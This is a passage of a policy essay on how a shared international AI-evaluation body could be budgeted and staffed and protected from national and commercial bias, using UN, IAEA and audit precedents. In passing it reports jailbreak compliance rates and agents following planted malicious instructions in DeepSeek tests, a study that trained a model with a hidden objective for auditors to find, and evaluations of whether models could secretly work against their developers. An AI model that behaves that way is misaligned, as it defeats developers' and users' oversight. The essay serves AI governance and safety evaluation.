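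The supply of models can stop for reasons other than money. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts from press reports that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI had no legal power to demand the models, and access resumed after 17 days. An evaluator that loses access has nothing to test from the first day, whereas the UN kept most of its missions going for months while its largest payer was in arrears.

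### Why evaluators may be scarcer than money

An institute with an extra £10 million can rent computing power within weeks. Hiring ten people who know how to draw out a new model's dangerous abilities is much harder, because few people have done that work and AI companies want them too. AISI advertised research posts in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service, but a leading AI company can often offer several times as much once shares are included.

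AISI has still recruited top technical people at lower salaries than the private sector pays, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who call its technical staff its most critical asset. The work has attractions that a company may not offer, such as public service and access to models from several developers. But a new international body might have neither AISI's reputation nor its early access to famous models, and would then have to pay more.

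The need for security clearances further reduces the number of people a shared body could use. Some tests of whether AI models can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks draw on secret information. American clearances normally go only to American citizens, and no authority can clear people on behalf of every government. To run these tests itself, a shared body would need its member states to accept each other's vetting of their own nationals, which allies might do but rivals probably would not. It could instead leave secret tests to national institutes, but then its own staff would miss some of the most important work.

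Many of the best candidates gained their experience at the companies whose models they would test. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, had led a research team at OpenAI. A body that refused to hire such people would exclude many of the most experienced candidates. Evaluators may also want to work for a developer later, so a long ban on doing so would deter some good applicants.

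The supply of evaluators will probably grow. Cavanaugh and Camilleri estimate that 12,500 people work in Britain's AI assurance industry, which tests and audits AI systems. Most of them presumably check ordinary business software and have never tested a frontier model, though some could learn to. But private firms will be bidding for the same evaluators, even if the industry's worldwide sales in 2030 are only a tenth of the highest forecast, $276 billion.

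### A budget for 100 people

The following budget is for a hypothetical testing body with 100 staff. The unit costs are round numbers, assumed to show how the parts of the budget fit together. The evaluators' average salary is close to the top of AISI's 2025 range.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 60 people at $200,000 | $12.0 million |
| Other staff | 40 people at $100,000 | $4.0 million |
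| Pensions, insurance and relocation | 30% of pay | $4.8 million |
| Computing | 500 AI chips, rented all year at $3 an hour each | $13.1 million |
| Secure premises | $30,000 per person | $3.0 million |
| Travel, translation, legal advice and audit | Fixed sum | $2.0 million |
| **Total** | | **$38.9 million** |

The total is close to what the UN charged its members for six months of peacekeeping on the Golan Heights, and less than 1% of the annual UN peacekeeping budget. If the body had to double its evaluators' pay to compete with companies, the total would rise by $15.6 million, or 40%, to $54.5 million. A group of rich states could still afford that easily.

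The computing figure is the least certain. In July 2026 AISI warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A body with too few chips could therefore publish a falsely reassuring result, even if its staff were excellent.

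A late payer could cause that. If all UN members joined and paid on the peacekeeping scale, the United States would owe about $10.2 million, China $9.2 million and Rwanda about $117. If the United States withheld its share, the body could not quickly cut salaries or rent, so it would probably cut its computing budget from $13.1 million to $2.9 million. It would still have 100 staff and a headquarters, but its tests would be much weaker. A cash reserve of six months' spending would cost the founders about $19 million and would cover the loss of the American share for nearly two years.

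Now suppose half the staff in each group are on secondment. Their home employers keep paying their salaries and benefits, and the body gives each seconded employee $40,000 a year for housing and travel.

| | All staff on the payroll | Half the staff seconded |
|---|---|---|
| Paid from members' dues | $38.9 million | $30.5 million |
| Paid by home employers | $0 | $10.4 million |
| **Total** | **$38.9 million** | **$40.9 million** |

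Members' dues fall by about 22%, but the total cost rises slightly because of the allowances. Secondment mostly moves the cost to whoever sends the staff. If the body had ten members with equal dues, each would pay $3.05 million. If five of them sent ten people each, each of those five would also pay $2.08 million in salaries and benefits, and so contribute 68% more than each of the other five.

The senders might accept this, because their people would come home with useful experience. If not, the body could reduce their dues or reimburse them as the UN reimburses governments for troops. Full reimbursement would cancel the saving, but the body might still gain people it could not otherwise hire, since a government scientist may accept two years abroad more readily than a permanent move.

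Turnover is another drawback. With 50 secondees on two-year terms, the body would take in 25 new people every year. If each took three months to get clearance and learn the methods, the body would lose just over six person-years of work annually, an eighth of the secondees' total. It would also have to make sure that secondees took no instructions from those who sent them.

### Would rich states pay while others send people?

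The peacekeeping pattern depends on countries that have many trained soldiers and can employ them fairly cheaply. The UN's rate of $1,448 a month per soldier comes to about $17,400 a year. An evaluator in the invented budget costs about 15 times as much, at $260,000 with benefits. Many governments would gladly send people for that money, but few have experienced evaluators to spare. Most of those evaluators work in a few countries, above all the United States, Britain and China, which would also owe a large part of the dues. The second-largest supplier of AI evaluators would therefore probably be one of the largest payers too, whereas Nepal can be the second-largest supplier of peacekeepers and pay almost nothing.

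The joint tests support the same conclusion, since Britain and Singapore supplied most of the leadership, software and computing. South Korea went from translating to running half of a test, which shows that a country can take on a larger role quickly, although South Korea already had a strong technology industry to recruit from.

Part of the pattern could carry over to a shared AI body. Rich members could pay poorer ones at a standard rate for local knowledge, such as rating answers in Kiswahili or writing tasks about Kenyan scams. Even at $50 an hour, the estimated 47 hours of rating per language in the second joint exercise would cost only about $2,350. Staff from many countries might also sort incident reports after a few months' training. But a body that gave poorer members only these jobs would leave the design of the tests to the states that pay.

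The strongest objection is that talent is much more widespread than evaluation jobs. Many specialists from India, Nigeria or Brazil have moved abroad because the work is there, and others could learn it with training. A shared body could hire these people directly at international salaries, even if their governments had no staff to lend.

Direct hiring could hurt the countries it was meant to include, because a small ministry that permanently lost its best AI specialist to the body would get no reimbursement. Fixed terms would help, as would paying the ministry to train a replacement. On the figures above, funding twenty trainees at $50,000 each would cost the body $1 million a year, less than a tenth of what it spends on computing.

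## Do national interests bias the work?

A government can limit what foreign evaluators learn about its companies' models by influencing when they get the models, without changing the tests. The United States showed in September 2026 that it had this power over AISI.

### The dispute over British access

The first public sign of trouble concerned Mythos 5.1, a new version of Anthropic's model for cybersecurity work. In a letter published that month, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to it (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the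 National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

The request followed a summer in which the US government tightened control over access to AI models. In June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, citing national security. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself*. CNBC later reported that the government would have to approve the companies' lists of trusted partners for their most advanced models. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, a White House official denied that the government approved releases and said the companies' participation was voluntary.

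A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a model that finds unknown flaws in software is dangerous to anyone who hasn't yet fixed them, and each extra organisation that holds it gives thieves another place to steal it from. But the official also said the rule applied "because they're American companies", which is a claim to control rather than a security reason. Either motive would have produced the same request, so the request doesn't show which one mattered more.

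Business Standard reported that British officials played down the effect and said AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies. The timing was awkward because Burnham had spent that week at the United Nations promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety and Britain as an "honest broker" between countries. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, privately lobbied for a reversal. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that he had succeeded, and Narayan announced the next day that AISI was testing the latest models. According to NDTV Profit, he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping ministers and technology executives reach the breakthrough.

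The usual figure of 17 days for the interruption is imprecise. It matches the gap between the Politico and Telegraph reports, but Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1 before the first report. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. The request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, but the only model under test that Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not say whether American agencies would still go first. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

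OpenAI, at least, did share a model again. On 1 December AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI said AISI had examined the second before its release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The model broke into a simulated company network in 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50. AISI had spent five months building that test and had expected it to last much longer. AISI also warned that the results were "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported. Nothing in this suggests that Britain softened its report in exchange for renewed access, though one report is weak evidence.

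Even a short delay can reduce testing. If a developer gives evaluators 30 days before a release and a government delay takes up the first 17, the evaluators have 13 left. They will probably run fewer tests, even if they run each one honestly.

### American tests of Chinese models

The American counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs it to study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them. CAISI must also assess the state of international competition and look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in what the plan calls adversaries' AI. NIST describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. These instructions give CAISI a reason to look harder for faults in Chinese models than in American ones.

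CAISI's first large evaluation of Chinese models, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

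CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. This ratio can make a small difference sound large. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports rates of about 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek, compared with 2–3% for the American models. The choice of topic also matters, because a test of one government's propaganda can't show whether a model defers to another's.

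In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the software developer Eric Hartford called the evaluation a political "hit piece" and objected that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware. That objection doesn't address CAISI's main security finding, which was that outsiders could easily misuse or hijack the models. He has a better case about the presentation, because the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made a much stronger claim than the evaluators did. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* noted that CAISI itself had cautioned that the results were preliminary, that its measurements had known limitations and that it was not claiming any model was better overall.

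CAISI documented its later work on DeepSeek V4 Pro more carefully. It concluded in May 2026 that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures indicated that it matched American models released about two months earlier. Both organisations chose their own tests and had an interest in the result. The table compares V4 with the strongest American model CAISI tested, using scores from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. The maths row averages three contests.

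| Test | Origin | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | CAISI, from a university's collection | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| Translating software between languages | CAISI, not public | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| Abstract puzzles | ARC Prize Foundation, not public | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Fixing software bugs | Public benchmark | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | Public benchmark | 96% | 90% | 6 |
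| Science reasoning | OpenAI | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| Maths contests | Public competitions | 98% | 96% | 2 |

CAISI built two of the three tests that show wide gaps, which could suggest bias, but the third uses puzzles from an independent foundation. Tests that developers haven't seen are harder to train for, so some of DeepSeek's strength on public tests could come from familiarity with the questions. CAISI also fixed its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, used the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one test to check that it was running the model properly. Fixing the set in advance stops an evaluator from dropping inconvenient tests afterwards, but not from choosing tests on which it expects its own country's models to do well.

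The size of the gap also depends on how the scores are combined. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, so the single hacking test counted for a fifth of the total and each of the three maths contests for a fifteenth. CAISI used a statistical model that also estimates how hard each task is, but simple averages show how much the weighting matters. GPT-5.5 leads by about 20 points if each subject counts equally and by about 14 if each of the nine tests does. Both weightings are defensible and put the American model first, but a government that wanted to show a bigger lead would have reason to prefer weighting by subject.

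CAISI has published a finding that favoured China, which is the strongest evidence that it doesn't simply write what Washington would like. It included among its main results that DeepSeek's V4 cost less to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, although one of its headline claims in 2025 had been that DeepSeek's models were more expensive.

AISI then joined CAISI in testing Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, while the leading American models completed 28.5. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* acknowledges that the institutes ran only a few tests and that K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures maximum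 ability rather than ordinary use. British participation makes an anti-Chinese slant somewhat less likely, though Britain is an American ally and wanted continued access to American models.

The larger imbalance is in which results are made public. In late 2024 the American institute, under its earlier name, published the results of pre-release tests it had run with AISI on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI signed new agreements for such tests in May 2026. The next month, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials including the national cyber director told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. The Kimi K3 assessment still came out in July. If officials let CAISI report on Chinese models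 but keep its tests of American ones private, the public would get a one-sided picture even if every published number were accurate.

A close Chinese counterpart to the DeepSeek evaluation is hard to find. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested American and Chinese models for dangerous abilities. It placed all of them below its "red lines" and sorted them by type of risk rather than ranking the two countries. The paper was milder in tone than the DeepSeek evaluation, but the laboratory had a different task, so the difference doesn't show that Chinese evaluators are less partial.

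### Nationality bias in courts and sport

Nobody has measured how much an AI evaluator's nationality affects the results, but researchers have measured the effect of nationality on judges in international courts and at the Winter Olympics.

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has 15 judges of different nationalities. A state with no national among them may appoint a judge for its own case. *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005) analysed the judges' votes in disputes since 1946. Judges voted for their own country about 90% of the time. The average across both sides of every case is necessarily 50%, because a vote for one state is a vote against the other. Judges also tended to favour states about as rich as their own. There was weaker evidence that they favoured states with similar political systems, and little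 or no sign that military alliances affected their votes.

Selection may explain some of that 90%. A government appointing a judge for one case will look for somebody who already agrees with its legal position, and that person could vote sincerely. The effect on the outcome is the same as if the judge had deliberately favored the government, but it needs a different remedy, because an oath of impartiality does little to change how an honest judge votes.

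Sport allows a cleaner comparison because several judges score the same performance. *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (Zitzewitz, 2006) compares the marks judges gave athletes from their own countries with the marks their colleagues gave the same athletes. Judges favoured their compatriots in ski jumping and figure skating. The bias varied with the stakes, the amount of scrutiny and how subjective the mark was.

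Ski-jumping judges adjusted their own marks to partly offset a colleague's bias, while figure-skating judges seemed to trade votes. Biased judges were less likely to be chosen for the Olympics in ski jumping, where a central body picked them, and more likely in figure skating, where national federations did. A shared AI body that lets each government name its own evaluators would be using figure skating's selection method.

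After scandals in 1998 and 2002, figure skating's governing body concealed which judge had given which mark, to make vote trading harder. In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2014), Zitzewitz found that skaters' advantage from having a judge from their own country on the panel rose slightly afterwards. Secrecy can protect an evaluator from a government's anger, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing a pattern in that evaluator's ratings.

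Much technical testing leaves less room for this kind of bias than judging a court case or a skating competition, because software can record whether a program broke into a simulated network. AI testing is most like those kinds of judging when people rate answers as acceptable, or when a committee decides whether a model's hacking ability is too dangerous for release. But unlike skating judges, who can't choose the skater's routine, AI evaluators can choose the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts. The 90% figure is therefore not a forecast for AI testing, and a test could be unfair even if its scoring showed little bias.

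### The UN inspectors in Iraq

The best-known case of a government misusing a technical body involved the body's staff and equipment rather than its findings. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The UN had few experts on these weapons, so UNSCOM borrowed specialists from governments, which generally kept paying them. UNSCOM also relied on governments for equipment and intelligence, including a U-2 spy plane that the United States supplied for aerial photographs.

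Iraq lied to the inspectors and moved material ahead of their visits, so UNSCOM had good reason to accept this help. By the mid-1990s, UNSCOM was intercepting Iraqi radio traffic to learn how the concealment worked. It had also installed cameras at weapons-related sites, and relay masts carried the pictures to Baghdad.

In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post that American intelligence had hidden its own antennas in that network without UNSCOM's knowledge. The antennas had picked up Iraqi military communications for up to three years, many of them unrelated to banned weapons. The men who installed and maintained them had worked under UN cover. Iraq's long-standing accusation that the inspectors were spies was therefore partly right.

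The spying damaged UNSCOM's access and standing, but it didn't make its technical findings false. UNSCOM had uncovered a real germ-weapons programme, which Iraq admitted in 1995 after years of denial. UNSCOM withdrew in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and Iraq kept weapons inspectors out for almost four years. The revelations weren't the only cause, since Iraq had obstructed inspections long before the spying became public, but they made it very hard for UNSCOM's defenders on the Security Council to argue for sending it back.

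The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 through Resolution 1284, which set up the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its staff were to be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to seek or take instructions from any government. The resolution also called for recruitment from "the broadest possible geographical base" and for technical and cultural training. UNMOVIC paid its inspectors itself, using a small share of Iraq's oil revenue. Hans Blix, who led it, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that UNMOVIC give them none in return.

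UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003. It reported many unanswered questions but no proof of the weapons stockpiles that the American and British governments said Iraq had. After the invasion, American-led investigators found no stockpiles either. UNMOVIC's cautious findings proved much more accurate than the national intelligence it was under pressure to confirm. The staffing rules can't fully explain this, because Blix's own judgement must also have contributed.

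An AI body would face a similar temptation. An evaluator working at a developer's premises might learn how the company trains and protects its models, which major intelligence services would like to know. National institutes also share results with their own security agencies for good reasons. When AISI published its December findings, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, used them to tell British organisations what to fix. A Chinese developer asked to admit AISI's staff would notice this link to British intelligence.

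### What the remedies would cost

Making evaluators international civil servants ends their home government's control of their pay and gives them a rule to cite if an official pressures them. The body must then pay them itself, which in the invented budget for 100 staff adds $8.4 million a year to members' dues compared with having half the staff on secondment. Rich states could afford this, but some of the best government scientists might decline to give up a secure post. A contract also doesn't change where people expect to work afterwards. Employment rules would not have revealed the antennas inside UNSCOM's masts either. To find such devices, the body needs its own engineers who can inspect donated equipment.

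Mixing nationalities on a team reduces the effect of any one person's bias. Suppose five people rate a model's danger out of 100. Four say 60, and the fifth, whose country built the model, says 40. The average falls to 56, but the median (the middle score) stays at 60. The median would move only if at least three raters leaned the same way, so a team from five allied countries, whose raters may share a bias, would offer less protection than its mix of nationalities suggests. Mixing also means showing sensitive material to citizens of more countries. Developers might accept that for ratings of ordinary chatbot answers, but they would probably refuse it for details of how a model designs a cyberattack.

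The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty offers a precedent for recusal, in which people step aside from cases involving their own country. Once in force, the treaty would bar nationals of the inspected state and of the state that requested the inspection from joining the inspection team. The rule sensibly excludes possible accusers as well as possible defenders, but AI expertise is concentrated in the countries it would exclude most often. If a body had 60 evaluators, including 24 Americans and 12 Chinese, barring the Americans from evaluating an American model would leave 36. Barring the Chinese too, on the ground that they might want the model to fail, would leave 24. A narrower rule would let everyone help run the tests and require recusal only from the people who choose the tests and judge the results.

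Repeat testing by a second institute is probably the best check on the numbers, because it catches honest mistakes as well as slanted results. In the 2024 joint test of Llama, for example, three teams found the faulty settings behind Singapore's low score. Repeating every test would be expensive, but the invented body could repeat a fifth of its tests for about $2.6 million a year in computing. The second institute needs to work separately, though. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, so a mistake in their shared method would appear in both sets of results.

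The two institutes should also have different interests. Anyone can download DeepSeek V4, so a laboratory in India or China could rerun CAISI's public benchmarks and publish the results. It couldn't rerun the software-translation test, on which V4 did badly, because CAISI keeps the questions private. CAISI could, however, let a trusted foreign institute use the questions on secure premises. To test an unreleased American model at all, the second institute would need the developer's permission and, judging by events in September 2026, perhaps the White House's as well.

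States can also protect themselves by refusing particular inspectors. Under the IAEA's standard agreements, the agency needs a state's consent for each inspector it assigns there. If the state objects, the agency must propose someone else, and its board can consider repeated refusals that obstruct inspections. A state can therefore keep out a person it suspects of spying and still accept inspections, which some states might not have agreed to without this rule.

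Iran has used this right in ways that weakened inspections. It barred 38 inspectors in January 2007, a month after the Security Council imposed sanctions on it, and two more in 2010 after disputing what they had reported. In September 2023 it withdrew permission from several others. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said this removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran, including people with unique knowledge of uranium enrichment. He acknowledged that the agreement formally allowed the decision but condemned it as disproportionate. The agency could still send other inspectors, but they would not know the plants as well.

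Iraq went further in November 1997 and expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors as a group. UNSCOM withdrew nearly all its other inspectors so that Iraq could not choose them by nationality. Iraq let the Americans return about a week later. The withdrawal worked because the Security Council was still united enough to put pressure on Iraq. An AI body that pulled out of the United States or China in protest would have no such backing, since either country could veto a Security Council resolution.

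The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a compromise in which a state may strike people off the list of inspectors in advance, but can't remove anyone from the team once it has notice of an inspection. An AI body could adopt the same rule and limit how many people each state may strike off. It would still need replacements with similar skills. If only a few dozen people in the world can draw out a new model's most dangerous abilities, a state could seriously weaken evaluations by striking off ten of them, without breaking the rules.

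## Do commercial interests bias the work?

An evaluator that needs a developer's money, models or goodwill has a reason to go easy on it, even if the developer never asks for a favour. Suppose a testing firm earns $2 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that contract from 10% to 40%. Publishing the report then costs the firm an expected $600,000 a year. The money can affect the work even if nobody at the firm does this sum. A tester might rerun a test that gave an alarming result but accept a reassuring one the first time, or write "some evidence" where "strong evidence" would be fairer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, warn that such interests can influence which evidence experts notice and pursue, without conscious intent.

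Credit ratings are their main example of failure. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. The agencies gave top ratings to securities built on risky mortgages. But many people without this conflict of interest also misjudged the housing market, so we can't tell from the crisis how much of the agencies' error came from being paid by the banks. An experiment in India comes much closer to measuring the effect of who pays.

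### The Gujarat pollution audits

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires its more polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. The plants used to choose and pay these auditors, who reported to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different system. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

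Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent technical colleges then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. The auditors knew these "back-checks" might happen, and in the second year they also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

The engineers made some of the same checks at plants under the old rules and found that auditors there were badly misreporting. The auditors had recorded 7% of plants as breaking the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement didn't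 come simply from using more honest people.

The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affected both their reports and the plants' behaviour. But the researchers changed several things together, so their results don't show how much paying auditors from a pool would have achieved alone.

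### What AI testing could copy

The central pool would be the easiest part to copy because it needs only a fund and somebody independent to run it. Random assignment is harder because AI has only a handful of frontier developers and not many more organisations able to test their best models. If four evaluators were qualified for a test, each would be assigned to the same developer about once every four models, and would still have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Random assignment would at least stop the developer from always picking the most lenient of the four.

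Back-checks would only partly work for AI evaluation. Two engineers can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, says it is very difficult to learn much from test results about a model outside the settings tested. A second team that reran the same tests would catch a false score, but not an evaluator who had honestly reported the results of an easy test.

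A shared body could test evaluators using models with known faults. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the model's parameters and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could use the model only as a customer would, and failed. Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping proficiency tests into evaluators' ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do, so that evaluators don't know which cases are real. A doctored model could serve as such a test and, much like the back-checks in Gujarat, would give the body a correct answer against which to judge an evaluator.

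The legal setting would be the hardest part to reproduce for AI. Gujarat's plants had to accept an audit, and the regulator could close a plant that broke the rules. Honest reports reduced pollution partly because they went to a regulator with that power. Most frontier AI testing is still voluntary, and evaluators can't impose penalties.

### Testing by permission

AISI takes no fee from the developers whose models it tests, but it needs their permission, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that removing that need would require legislation. They also see growing competition for AISI from other public bodies and American non-profits. A developer that found AISI too demanding could therefore take its next model elsewhere and still advertise independent testing. Anthropic and Amazon back AISI's research fund, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with them.

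Developers also depend on AISI to some extent. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, which helps developers avoid some expensive and embarrassing failures, and governments probably trust its reports more than a company's own assurances. Its December report on OpenAI's latest models was also fairly critical. But the September dispute with Washington showed that access can stop even when the developer hasn't complained.

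### The FrontierMath dispute

A developer can also fund a test that is used to evaluate its own models. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a collection of very hard, unpublished maths problems. In December OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch had not disclosed until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

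In January 2025 a contractor complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. He said its contract had prevented disclosure until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, but had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch was preparing a set that OpenAI could not see in full.

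No evidence emerged that OpenAI broke this agreement. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but that model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, probably used less computing power, and faced a somewhat different set of problems. The gap between the scores doesn't prove that anyone cheated. But outsiders had to trust OpenAI's word about how it used an exam it had paid for. A shared body that accepted test questions as an in-kind contribution would have the same problem unless the donor gave up its copy or the body wrote some questions of its own.

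### How non-profit evaluators are paid and what they may publish

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks, depends on donations and does not take payment from developers for its evaluations. It has accepted free access to models and free computing credits, so it still needs developers' goodwill. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. Despite the disclosure, readers couldn't know what the report would have contained without that condition.

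METR's work also provides good evidence that an evaluator given a company's confidential material doesn't always agree with the company. Anthropic gave METR unpublished information about the risk that Claude models would automate research and development, and had judged the resulting catastrophic risk to be very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that judgement. However, METR is funded by donations, which makes it easier to publish such a conclusion than it would be for a firm that depends on contracts.

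Donations may not pay for much more of this work. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the main evaluators as a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, that a multitrillion-dollar industry has suddenly asked for help. Donors may also have their own views. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, professional networks and beliefs about which AI risks matter. A charity-funded evaluator might take no company money and still overlook a harm that nobody in its circle worries about.

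Better technology can protect secrets during testing, but someone still has to decide who gets to read the findings. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Google's Gemini inside a secure computing environment. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google couldn't see the questions and AVERI couldn't see the model's parameters. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. It then gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, so the public learned that Gemini had been independently tested but not how it performed.

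### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much closer access. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should slow their progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment for OpenAI. Later that month, executives of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that included working with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

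Negotiations over what the evaluators could publish soon became difficult. Amodei had written that they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods and conclusions and decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports but said it would redact confidential information.

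Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Accenture also earns money by helping companies adopt Anthropic's models, under a partnership the two announced in December 2025. A damaging report by Faculty could therefore hurt Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's. Nobody has shown that this conflict of interest has affected Faculty's work, but under Anthropic's stated policy a new firm like Faculty would also need approval for its reports.

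OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, set out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Task | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
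| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment depends on agreeing its scope |
| Transluce | Review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

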